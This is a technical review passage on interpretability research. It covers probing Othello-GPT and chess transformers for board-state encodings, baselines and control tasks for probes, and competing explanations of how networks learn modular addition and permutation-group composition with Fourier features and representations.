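Nanda called this a pathological example for linear probes. A disc that stays black for ten moves changes sign along the ownership direction ten times. Averaged over many positions, black and white discs have the same value along that direction.

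### Two hidden units are enough

A nonlinear probe can get the product from an absolute value:

*m* × *t* = |*m* + *t*| − 1.

A hidden layer with two units can compute |*z*|, since |*z*| = ReLU(*z*) + ReLU(−*z*). For *z* = *m* + *t*, the units are *h*₁ = ReLU(*m* + *t*) and *h*₂ = ReLU(−*m* − *t*).

| Case | *m* + *t* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black to move, mine | 2 | 2 | 0 | +1 (black) |
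| Black to move, theirs | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 (white) |
| White to move, mine | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 (white) |
| White to move, theirs | −2 | 0 | 2 | +1 (black) |

The unit *h*₁ is active only for the mover's own disc on Black's turn, and *h*₂ only for an opposing disc on White's turn. These are the only two cases in which a disc is black. An empty square (*m* = 0) gives a total of 0, halfway between the totals for black and white, so the same two units can distinguish black, white and empty squares.

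Nanda speculated that the 2022 nonlinear probes extracted "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour" and combined them. The algebra shows that a small hidden layer could compute colour from these two quantities, but the trained probes may have computed it differently. One test would be to delete the direction that indicates whose turn it is and rerun the probes without retraining them. If Nanda is right, they should lose the ability to tell black from white, while a linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" should be largely unaffected.

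The same account would explain why Li and colleagues could edit the board using black and white labels. In any single position the turn is fixed, so changing a disc from black to white is the same as changing its owner. The gradient of a nonlinear probe depends on the activation it starts from, so when the target is white it can point towards "theirs" on Black's turns and "mine" on White's. A linear probe has only one direction for "white", which would have to represent "theirs" on one player's turns and "mine" on the other's.

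### Information that a linear probe can't use

If the activations contain *m* and *t*, they determine colour completely, even though the probes failed to recover it. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) uses an encrypted document to illustrate the difference between information that is present and information that is usable. In the standard mathematical sense, the encrypted text carries as much information about the document's topic as the plain text does, because someone could in principle decrypt it, but a reader without the key learns nothing from it.

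They therefore measure usable information, meaning only the information that a chosen family of probes can extract. A disc that is equally likely to be black or white has one bit of uncertainty. In the four-case example, linear probes can extract none of that bit from *m* and *t*, while probes with two hidden units can extract all of it.

In this framework, choosing a family of probes means hypothesizing how the network encodes a property. The failure of the linear probes in 2022 counted against the hypothesis that black and white are directions in the residual stream. It was not evidence against some other description of the same board being linear, and one turned out to be.

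### Why the linear probe still scored about 80%

Empty squares account for most of the score of a probe for black and white. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from filled ones with 98.9% accuracy between the first layer's attention heads and its MLP. A probe that identifies empty squares correctly and guesses the colour of every filled square at random already scores about 73%.

If the best linear probe of 2022 read every empty square correctly, it got about 62% of the discs right. The later linear black/white probe in *How High Is 0.6?* did worse. It scored 74.5% overall, or about 53% of discs on the same assumption, which is barely better than chance. Nanda and colleagues also got about 75%, with far more training data, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the difference from 2022.

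Several features of the game could help a probe predict colours without tracking flips. Many discs keep the colour they had when a player placed them. In *How High Is 0.6?*, a classifier given who placed each disc and when, but no information about flips, got 64% of discs right. Real positions are also less balanced than the four-case table. A player who has just moved has added a disc and flipped at least one more, so on Black's turns a disc is somewhat more likely to be white, and a linear probe can use that correlation.

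### Floors, ceilings and conditional probing

An accuracy of 75% or 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how much of it comes easily. *How High Is 0.6?* measures probe scores between two reference points. The floor is the best score available from a stated set of simple inputs. The ceiling is the best score available from everything the network received. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe's normalised score is the share of the headroom it recovers:

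(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. The floor depends on which inputs count as simple, so the study used three sets of inputs, each containing the one before. The smallest has only the move number and the square's position. The next adds details of the last four moves. The largest adds who placed a disc on the square and how long ago, which amounts to the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped.

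| Inputs for the floor | Floor, black/white | Recovered by linear probe, black/white | Recovered by nonlinear probe, black/white | Recovered by linear probe, mine/theirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 0.62 | 33% | 72% | 96% |
| Also recent moves | 0.66 | 24% | 68% | 96% |
| Also who placed each disc | 0.80 | −30% | 45% | 92% |

The floors for "mine" and "theirs" are within about 0.01 of those for black and white. Measured against the smallest set, the linear black/white probe appears to recover a third of the available information, but against the largest it does worse than a classifier that doesn't use the network. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" keeps nearly all of its advantage.

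A probe on the activations can score below the baseline even when the activations contain information the baseline lacks. For example, if the activations recorded only which discs had flipped and not who placed them, the probe would score badly, although the flips are exactly what the placement record lacks. Hewitt and colleagues designed conditional probing for such cases. The researcher trains one probe on the baseline inputs and another on the baseline inputs and the activations together, then subtracts the first accuracy from the second. The difference measures what the activations add, without penalizing them for omitting what the baseline already supplies.

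For Othello-GPT, adding the activations to the full placement record barely changed a linear probe's accuracy on black and white, which went from 0.768 to 0.767. On "mine" and "theirs", it raised accuracy by 0.180, to 0.989. At the layer tested, the activations therefore did not help linear probes distinguish black from white any better than the placement record alone.

The product problem also appears in the floors, which involve no network. The placement features describe who placed each disc relative to the player to move. From these features, a linear classifier scored about 0.80 on "mine" and "theirs" but only 0.76 on black and white. A classifier built from decision trees, which can combine features, scored 0.81 and 0.80, probably because it could multiply ownership by turn and the linear classifier could not. Recording placement by colour would have raised the linear floor for black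 and white, so the gain of −0.001 is not due to an unfairly high floor.

The study has a single author and used 1,000 games, with about 4,700 training positions per square. Its nonlinear black/white probe reached only 89%, compared with about 98% in the earlier studies, so the 45% in the table is a minimum. A floor that approximated flips with simple rules would be higher, which would lower every normalised score.

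High scores need the same scrutiny. *How High Is 0.6?* also re-examined linear probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations. Those probes were 94% to 98% accurate, but a classifier that used only the words of the conversation was 92% to 98% accurate. The chatbot probes are therefore much weaker evidence about what the network computes than the "mine" and "theirs" probe, even though their accuracy is nearly as high.

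### The comparison in chess

A chess network provides a second comparison of the two kinds of label. Karvonen (2024), in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, trained transformers to predict the next character in game records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". For each square, a linear probe chose among 13 answers: empty, or one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player.

In chess, the best probes classified 99.2% of squares correctly with "my piece" and "their piece" as labels. A linear probe with white and black as labels reached 86%, and probes on networks with random weights reached about 71%. The white and black labels probably worked as well as they did partly because chess pieces never change colour and many stay on their own side of the board for much of the game, so a piece's square often indicates its colour.

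The 99.2% accuracy is weaker evidence for a relative encoding than it looks, because Karvonen trained one set of probes on White's turns and another on Black's. Within either set, "mine" always refers to the same colour, so these probes would have worked just as well on a network that stored white and black. Only the drop to 86%, when one probe had to cover both turns, favours the relative encoding. Part of that drop may have another cause, because the separate probes read the activations at a full stop before White's moves and at a space before Black's. Nanda's finding in Othello-GPT that the two sets of directions are nearly opposite is stronger evidence.

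Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, repeated the separate probes on networks trained on 16 million human games. Accuracy was 99.6% for a 16-layer network and 99.1% for an 8-layer one, against about 75% for networks with random weights. This addressed a doubt about the Othello work, where the network trained on human games had given poor results. Karvonen suspected that network had been trained on too few games, and used about 120 times as many.

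He also tested whether the chess networks use the encoded board. In each of 5,000 positions, he found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the matching vector, such as "my pawn" on C2, from the residual stream. He then sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal with that piece gone. The edit raised the share of legal moves from about 41% to 92.0% for the larger network and 90.4% for the smaller. The edits had side effects, and in one example the network's other pawns became less distinct.

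These edits are ambiguous in the same way as the probes, since "my pawn" and "white pawn" are the same thing on White's turn. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) provides some independent support for the relative encoding. Its sparse autoencoders, which break each activation into a few directions without using labels, found a chess feature that detects a knight on F3 belonging to the player to move.

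### Control tasks and powerful probes

A flexible probe's success can be misleading. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) raise the general objection that if the activations preserve the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

Their control task measures how easily a probe can learn a task with no linguistic content. The researcher assigns each vocabulary word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and keeps that tag wherever the word occurs. A probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

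Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, an older language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improved accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points but made the probe much better at memorising. Reducing it to 10 units removed much of that ability with almost no loss of accuracy on real tags. Dropout, the most common way to constrain probes at the time, did not reliably help.

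In the Othello case, a probe with two hidden units should be highly selective for black and white even if the network stores only ownership and turn. Such a probe can multiply *m* by *t* but has little capacity to memorise random labels. High selectivity, which Barez and colleagues describe as a sign that the representation encodes the property, could therefore be misleading here.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes a related criticism. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best model for the control task simply memorises each word's tag. Performance on such a task is weak evidence of how well a probe can compute an answer from context.

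Control tasks can also make a probe look worse than it is. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest among the probes compared, although the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that a representation can't contain anything relevant to random labels. That assumption fails because a representation that identifies each word contains most of what the control task requires.

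These results limit what each kind of probe can establish. When a linear probe fails, the chosen labels can't be read from that layer as weighted sums of its activations. The information may still be present, and the network's own encoding may still be linear. When a nonlinear probe succeeds, a computation of that size can extract the information, but the probe may be doing some of the work that the network hasn't done. A linear probe that improves a lot on a good baseline is better evidence that the network has computed the property, or something very close to it.

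### Checks that could have exposed the labels

Researchers could have run several quick checks in 2022. Nanda later trained separate probes for odd and even moves and tested one on the other's moves. The other entries in the table are predictions based on the analysis above or on published scores.

| Check | Result to expect in Othello-GPT |
|---|---|
| Score only the filled squares | Between about 53% and 62% of discs correct, which makes the failure on colour obvious |
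| Give the linear probe *t* as an extra input | Almost no improvement, because it still can't multiply |
| Train separate probes for early, middle and late moves | Little improvement, because each group contains both players' turns |
| Train separate probes for odd and even moves | Nearly perfect accuracy, with nearly opposite directions |
| Test the odd-move probe on even moves | Most discs wrong, far below chance |
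| Train a separate probe for each move number | High accuracy, with directions that reverse from one move to the next |
| Shrink the nonlinear probe to two hidden units per square | Accuracy stays high if the probe multiplies ownership by turn |

Scoring the filled squares would have shown that the probes failed, but not how to fix them. Testing the odd-move probe on even moves is more informative, because a score far below chance means the probe picks up the right information with the sign reversed. If the network had no usable record of colour, the score would be near chance.

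Splitting the data reveals the problem only if the same player is to move throughout each part. Dividing games into thirds, though a reasonable check, would have shown almost nothing because each third mixes both players' turns. Splitting by individual move number is safer because it separates the turns even if no one suspects that they matter. A researcher who plotted one square's "black" direction for each move number would have seen it reverse with every move.

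*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control task built on the same idea. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. One control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, which preserves the success rate there but breaks any other link between activation and label. All 50 probes at the layers the study focuses on beat this control.

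In Othello, shuffling labels within each move number would have given a separate baseline for each turn. It would not have fixed a probe trained on all the moves together, because that probe would still have had to use one direction for both players' turns. Fixing that would have required training a separate probe for each move number. Each of the 59 probes would have had only about a fifty-ninth of the positions, but Li and colleagues could generate millions of random games, so they would have had enough data.

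## Corrections to the Fourier account, 2023–2025

Early work on modular addition correctly found that the networks store sines and cosines, whereas the first Othello probes looked for the wrong variables. Researchers disagreed about how a network computes an answer from these waves for *a* and *b*. Nanda and colleagues had left part of that computation unexplained, and from 2023 other groups proposed procedures that use the same waves differently.

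### The Pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition mod 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention weights. The constant weights made the second kind read equally from both numbers, so it could not use attention to multiply. Both kinds learned to add perfectly and arranged the numbers in circles.

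The network with constant attention averages the two points instead of composing two rotations. Liu and colleagues had seen in 2022 that the answer depends on which "pizza slice" contains the midpoint. The Pizza algorithm is a procedure for finding the slice:

1. Place *a* and *b* on a circle at the angles *wa* and *wb*, as in the Clock algorithm.
2. Take the midpoint of the two points, which is
   cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).
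3. Use the MLP to double the midpoint's angle, which gives
   |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))).
4. Score each possible answer *c* by comparing this vector with the point for *c*:
   |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The second factor in step 4 is the Clock's score. The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, so the strength of the output depends on *a* − *b*.

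The circle with seven marks shows the effect. All four pairs in the table sum to 1 mod 7, and the scores are for frequency 1.

| Pair | Marks apart | Clock, right answer | Pizza, right answer | Pizza, best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 3 and 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| 2 and 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The correct answer always scores highest, but its margin shrinks from 0.38 to 0.08 as the two numbers being added get farther apart. On a twelve-hour clock the margin can disappear, because pairs with different sums can have the same midpoint. For example, the midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both the centre of the circle.

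Step 3 needs only absolute values, which a pair of ReLU neurons can compute. Zhong and colleagues note that |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. For 3 and 5, the midpoint is (−0.562, −0.271), and 0.562 − 0.271 = 0.291 serves as the new cosine. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives 0.383 for the sine. The vector (0.291, 0.383) is shorter than the formula in step 3 requires, but it points at 52.7°, close to the number 1 at 51.4°.

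Trained networks use a version with more terms. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling only by running the MLP on every possible input, which treats it as a black box. The paper describes the MLP as performing numerical integration, with the sum over many neurons approximating an integral.

### How to tell a Clock from a Pizza

Both algorithms use circular embeddings and reach the right answers, so Zhong and colleagues used two other measurements to tell them apart.

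The first is gradient symmetry. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of nudging the point for *a* depends on where *b* is, and vice versa, so the two nudges usually have different effects on a logit. In the Pizza algorithm, only the sum of the two points matters, so the effects are the same. The researchers calculated the gradient of a logit with respect to each embedding, then averaged the cosine similarity of the two gradients over 100 random combinations of inputs and answer.

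The second measure, distance irrelevance, is how much the logits of the right answers vary among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, divided by how much they vary overall. A value near 0 means the difference largely determines the logit, as in a Pizza network.

| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
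| Accuracy using only the six largest principal components of the embedding | 91.4% | 100% |

When the researchers kept only one circle in the first network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular values of *a* − *b*. Pairs nearly opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another, so a network with several circles can handle pairs that it would get wrong with only one.

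The researchers also compared each formula with the first network's logits, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained at least 99.18% of the variance. The Clock formula explained about 75% despite describing the wrong algorithm, so a fairly high percentage does not show that a formula describes the right one. The Clock formula would explain about 80% even for a perfect Pizza network, because the two formulas differ only by a factor that is never negative. Nanda and colleagues measured 95% on their main network, which is above this limit, so that network's logits do not have the pure Pizza form. The 64% they found in another network is less conclusive.

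### Leftover circles

Zhong and colleagues found that the Pizza network's three main circles each had a companion at twice the frequency. A companion circle gives the right answer a score of −cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)). This is close to 1 for nearly opposite pairs, where the main circle is weakest. In the trained network the companions did little, and on their own they gave 16.7% accuracy. The researchers suspect that the companions form early to repair the main circles' errors and that weight decay later makes them unimportant.

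This may explain why the network that Nanda and colleagues studied stores frequency 31 but barely uses it. A companion to the key frequency 41 would have twice its frequency, 82, and mod 113 a wave of frequency 82 is equivalent to one of frequency 113 − 82 = 31. The match could be a coincidence, since an unused frequency picked at random would match one of the five key frequencies in this way about one time in ten.

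### What shifts a network from one to the other

To find out when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues blended learned and constant attention:

*M*′ = α*M* + (1 − α)*J*.

Here *M* holds the learned attention weights, every entry of *J* is 1, and α is the attention rate. The networks used the Pizza algorithm at low α and the Clock at high α, and the change between them was fairly sharp. Wider networks needed a higher α to switch to the Clock. Zhong and colleagues explain that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but improves attention less, because each attention weight is still a single number. Some networks near the boundary may run the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

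This picture leaves out most of the networks they trained. They compared only those whose first four principal components were almost pure waves, which was 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest had embeddings along lines or looping curves, and they did not work out the algorithms those networks use. A network that mixes two waves in one component would also fail this test, so the excluded networks may still use Fourier features.

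### Matrix representations

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the Clock algorithm to other groups. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element that undoes it (*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, 2026). The integers mod 113 form a group under addition. So do the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, known as *S*₅, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. The order matters in *S*₅, unlike in addition.

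A representation assigns a matrix to every element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. Three examples are enough to follow the dispute:

- For numbers mod 7, assign to *n* the matrix that rotates the plane by *n* × 51.4°. The matrix for 3 times the matrix for 5 is the matrix for 1.
- For rearrangements, assign 1 to those made of an even number of swaps and −1 to those made of an odd number. This is the sign representation, and its matrices are single numbers.
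- For *S*₅, take the 5 × 5 matrices that shuffle five coordinates. They never change a vector whose coordinates are all equal. Leaving out that direction gives the standard representation, which has four dimensions.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks look up the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), multiply them to get ρ(*ab*), and score each possible answer *c* by the trace of ρ(*abc*⁻¹), the sum of its diagonal entries. When *c* = *ab*, this matrix is the identity, which has the largest trace, so the right answer scores highest. For addition, the trace of the rotation matrix is 2cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which makes the Clock a special case.

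They tested this on a network with one hidden layer trained on *S*₅. The traces of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits, and replacing the logits with an approximation built from these traces reduced the loss by 70%. The embedding matrices had rank 17 out of a possible 120, which matches the total number of entries in a standard representation matrix (16) and a sign representation matrix (1). Removing the parts that the theory identified ruined performance, while removing the rest did no harm.

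This is much the same evidence as Nanda and colleagues gave for addition, and it looks just as good. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks consistently learn this algorithm, although the representations they use vary between training runs.

### Cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the same setup for rearrangements of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. Their acknowledgements thank Nanda, who co-authored the study they disputed, for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending" him.

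Their account uses subgroups and cosets. A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, and a coset is the set made by combining every element of a subgroup with one fixed element. In the numbers mod 6, {0, 3} is a subgroup, and its cosets are {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. For four objects, the six arrangements that leave object 4 last form a subgroup. Swapping the first and last objects in each gives the six arrangements with object 4 first, which form a coset.

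A neuron can check membership of a coset without multiplying matrices. Take a neuron that checks whether two rearrangements together move the object in place 5 to place 1. The first rearrangement moves that object to some place *k*. The second moves the object in some place *m* to place 1. The combination has the desired effect exactly when *k* = *m*. One of the neurons that Stander and colleagues describe adds two numbers:

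| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added if *k* is this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Added if *m* is this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The total is zero only when *k* = *m*. ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. If either neuron is active, the combined rearrangement does not move the object from place 5 to place 1, so the output layer can favour answers that don't make that move. The 25 combinations of starting and final place together identify every rearrangement of five objects.

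Stander and colleagues got this idea from plots of the neurons' inputs before the ReLU, in which one neuron's input took only a few distinct values. They then checked every neuron against all 156 subgroups of *S*₅ and all 1,455 of *S*₆. In 228 networks, more than 99.2% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and for most of these the variation within cosets was almost zero. In 126 of the 128 *S*₅ networks, removing the neurons without this property did not change the accuracy.

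They also predicted the results of several interventions. Changing the sign of both inputs to every neuron had no effect, because zero stays zero, but changing only one sign reduced accuracy to 0%. Replacing ReLU with an absolute value, which lets one neuron replace two, reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

### Why the evidence for matrices did not discriminate

Measuring how well traces fit the logits cannot distinguish matrix multiplication from a coset network, although the logits had seemed to be the clearest evidence for matrix multiplication. The trace of a permutation's matrix in the standard representation is one less than the number of objects the permutation leaves in place. For *abc*⁻¹, that is the number of objects that *ab* and *c* move to the same place, minus one. A coset network that weights every check equally would count the same objects, so the two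 accounts predict the same logits up to a constant. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this link.

Coset neurons can also explain the low rank of the embeddings. A function that is constant on the cosets of a subgroup can involve only certain representations, so coset neurons concentrate the weights on a few of them. The ablations could not distinguish the accounts either, because removing those representations also removes the coset neurons.

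Only two of the original claims were specific to matrix multiplication. One was that the embeddings work as a lookup table for the matrices, and the other was that the hidden layer multiplies them. Stander and colleagues found no evidence for either, except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers.

### An account that covers both

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that each side had described the individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how they work together. Their account starts from a set of vectors that every matrix of a representation rearranges among themselves. In one representation of the rearrangements of four objects, the vectors are the corners of a tetrahedron. Every matrix turns or reflects the tetrahedron onto itself, so each corner lands on a corner.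 For the standard representation of *S*₅, the set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

Each neuron applies the matrix for its input to one vector from the set, then projects the result onto a fixed direction. This projection is a weighted sum of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. It also takes only as many values as the set has vectors, so it is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had found. Wu and colleagues prove that a function with both properties must have this form.

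Together, the neurons for one set give the answer *c* the score

−Σ (*v* · ρ(*g*)*v*′) × ReLU(*u* · *v* − *u* · *v*′), with *g* = *a*⁻¹*cb*⁻¹.

The sum covers every pair of vectors *v* and *v*′ in the set, and *u* is the fixed direction. If *c* is right, *g* changes nothing, and the dot product is largest when *v* and *v*′ are the same vector. The ReLU is zero for those pairs, so they add nothing to the sum. If *c* is wrong, ρ(*g*) can move *v*′ onto a different vector *v*, and that pair can count against *c*.

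The formula explains why networks learn the standard representation more often than another four-dimensional one. The smallest set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other. The network needs a neuron for every pair, so the standard representation requires at least 25 neurons and the other at least 100. Counting dimensions, as the matrix account suggests, would predict no difference.

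To compare explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into programs that prove a minimum accuracy for a network. Trying every input gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding. A good explanation should allow a faster proof that still guarantees an accuracy close to the true one. The matrix account left the ReLU step as a black box. The coset account did allow a faster proof, but the guaranteed accuracy was 0% for all 100 networks tested. With the new account, the guaranteed accuracy averaged 50.4%, and the proof took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input.

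That average combines guarantees of at least 95% for 45 of the networks with guarantees of zero for about half. On inspection, many of the networks with a zero guarantee did differ from the account, for instance because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks. They also warn that a guarantee of zero is weak evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices that may be too pessimistic.

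Their check on the earlier interventions weakens the coset account more. They repeated the interventions on a network for which that account cannot hold, and the results went in the same direction. The successful predictions therefore gave little reason to prefer cosets over other explanations, although a failed prediction would have counted strongly against them.

### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

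By this point there were at least two algorithms for addition and several accounts for permutations. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that this variety is superficial and suggest that all the networks follow one template based on the Chinese remainder theorem.

The Chinese remainder theorem reduces one large remainder problem to several small ones. To find a number mod 91, it is enough to know its remainders after division by 7 and 13. If they are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and the two cosets have only one number in common.

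A wave can pick out a coset if its frequency shares a factor with the modulus. Mod 66, a wave of frequency 11 has the same value at any two numbers 6 apart. This is impossible when the modulus is prime, as 59, 67 and 113 are. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset as a run of numbers that are neighbours on the circle for a given frequency. In the mod 113 network, numbers 8 apart are neighbours at frequency 14, so a neuron that responds strongly to 20 also responds to 12 and 28. Neurons at other frequencies pick out different groups, and all the groups contain the right answer.

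The number of frequencies should then grow with the logarithm of the modulus *n*. If *m* frequencies are chosen at random and given equal weight, the right answer beats every other by more than δ*m* with probability at least *q* whenever

*m* > [2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2*q*)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

For a modulus of *n* = 113, six frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the correct answer leads by more than a tenth of the maximum score. A modulus ten times as large needs only two more frequencies. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies.

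McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and plain MLPs with one to four layers, on prime and composite moduli. The number of frequencies grew logarithmically, as predicted, in Clock-type and Pizza-type transformers and in MLPs. In the first layer, the input to nearly every neuron was close to the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b* with the same frequency. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves usually left accuracy at 100%. The later layers of transformers also needed waves in *a* + *b*.

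The result for *n* = 66 is more ambiguous. All the architectures preferred frequencies that give exact cosets, which the paper presents as strong evidence. But McCracken and colleagues had first expected networks to learn the actual Chinese remainder theorem wherever the modulus allowed it. They broadened this hypothesis after finding that a network often learned only one frequency that gives exact cosets, along with others that don't, and that the two kinds of neuron behaved alike.

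The broader version is harder to falsify, because any neuron that applies ReLU to a single wave is active on a run of neighbouring points, and the definition allows runs of almost any length. Approximate cosets therefore follow almost automatically once a network's neurons respond to single waves. The logarithmic count is a more informative success, although it comes from the need to separate right answers from wrong ones and would also hold for a Clock. The template is best read as a description of what the different algorithms have in common, with little detail about how any one of them combines *a* and *b*.

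McCracken and colleagues also conjecture that networks trained on any group will use approximate cosets. Their evidence from permutations relies on the coset account of Stander and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues had found incomplete. McCracken and colleagues did not test the groups in between. They also could not explain why a network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding uses about *n*/2 frequencies, while one with an added embedding or second layer uses only a handful.

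### Whether the Clock occurs at all

Much of the same group followed up with *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, grouped each network's MLP neurons by frequency, and examined the inputs to each group together. If attention had already composed the rotations, these inputs would trace a circle, with one point for each sum. If the network had only added the embeddings, they would fill a disc, because the midpoints between pairs of points on a circle are spread throughout its interior.

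Both networks produced a disc, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance. In both, the neurons were most active when *a* and *b* were close together, a pattern previously used to identify the Pizza. A network that received the two embeddings side by side, without adding them, produced a different shape, the surface of a doughnut in four dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally in practice.

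The disc is good evidence that attention did not do the multiplying before the MLP in this Clock network. It is harder to reconcile with the 33% gradient symmetry that Zhong and colleagues measured in their example Clock. A network that only adds two embeddings and passes the sum to an MLP should score 100%, so learned attention evidently affects the output in some other way. The original network also had two heads whose attention patterns produced products at frequencies 35 and 52, and a disc in a different network does not rule out those products. Many of the researchers also worked on the Chinese remainder account, so this is not an independent check of it.

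None of these disputes overturned the finding of waves in the addition networks or of representations in the permutation networks. Like Chughtai and colleagues, Stander and colleagues noticed early on that the activations concentrated on a few representations, but they only later worked out what the neurons were responding to. Any function on a group can be written in terms of the group's representations, including one that only compares where two permutations send an object, so finding representations does not show that a network multiplies matrices. Matrix multiplication was the natural guess because mathematicians use representations to turn combining group elements into multiplying matrices. Representations closely described the features of the *S*₅ networks, but they also suggested this operation, which Chughtai and colleagues reported finding and Stander and colleagues could not find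 in the same setup.

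## Why training produces Fourier features, and where else they have been found

Networks trained on modular addition learn Fourier features so regularly that several groups have tried to prove that they must. The proofs predict these features for idealised networks, and experiments have found them in many trained networks. But the proofs all came after researchers had seen the features, so they are not evidence that anyone foresaw them.

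### Margin maximisation

A network can give the right remainders without using waves. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) describes one that assigns two neurons to every pair of inputs. The two neurons cancel on every other pair, so they store one entry of the addition table. For *p* = 113 this takes 25,538 neurons, and their weights are spikes, which spread evenly over all frequencies. Since this network is also correct, something in training must favour the waves.

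Morwani and colleagues propose that training favours a large margin. The margin on one example is the right answer's logit minus the highest wrong answer's logit, and the network's margin is the smallest over all examples. Larger weights increase the margin of any correct network of this kind, so the comparison between networks holds the total size of the weights fixed. An earlier theorem links the margin to training by showing that, as the penalty on weights approaches zero, the network with the lowest penalised loss approaches the largest margin possible for the total size of its weights.

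The proof uses a network with one hidden layer, in which each neuron squares its input instead of applying ReLU. For inputs *a* and *b*, a neuron adds this to the logit of answer *c*:

(*u*<sub>*a*</sub> + *v*<sub>*b*</sub>)² *w*<sub>*c*</sub> = *u*<sub>*a*</sub>² *w*<sub>*c*</sub> + *v*<sub>*b*</sub>² *w*<sub>*c*</sub> + 2*u*<sub>*a*</sub>*v*<sub>*b*</sub>*w*<sub>*c*</sub>.

Only the last term depends on both inputs. Averaged over all pairs and all wrong answers, the neuron's contribution to the margin is proportional to

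Σ *û*(*k*) *v̂*(*k*) *ŵ*(−*k*), for all *k* except 0,

where the hats mark the Fourier coefficients of the three lists of weights. The squares of these coefficients have to fit within a fixed budget. If a neuron divides its budget equally between two frequencies, each coefficient shrinks by a factor of √2 and each product by 2√2. The two products together then come to only 71% of what a single frequency would give. Dividing the budget among all 56 frequencies mod 113 leaves 13%. A neuron therefore contributes most when all its weights are at one frequency.

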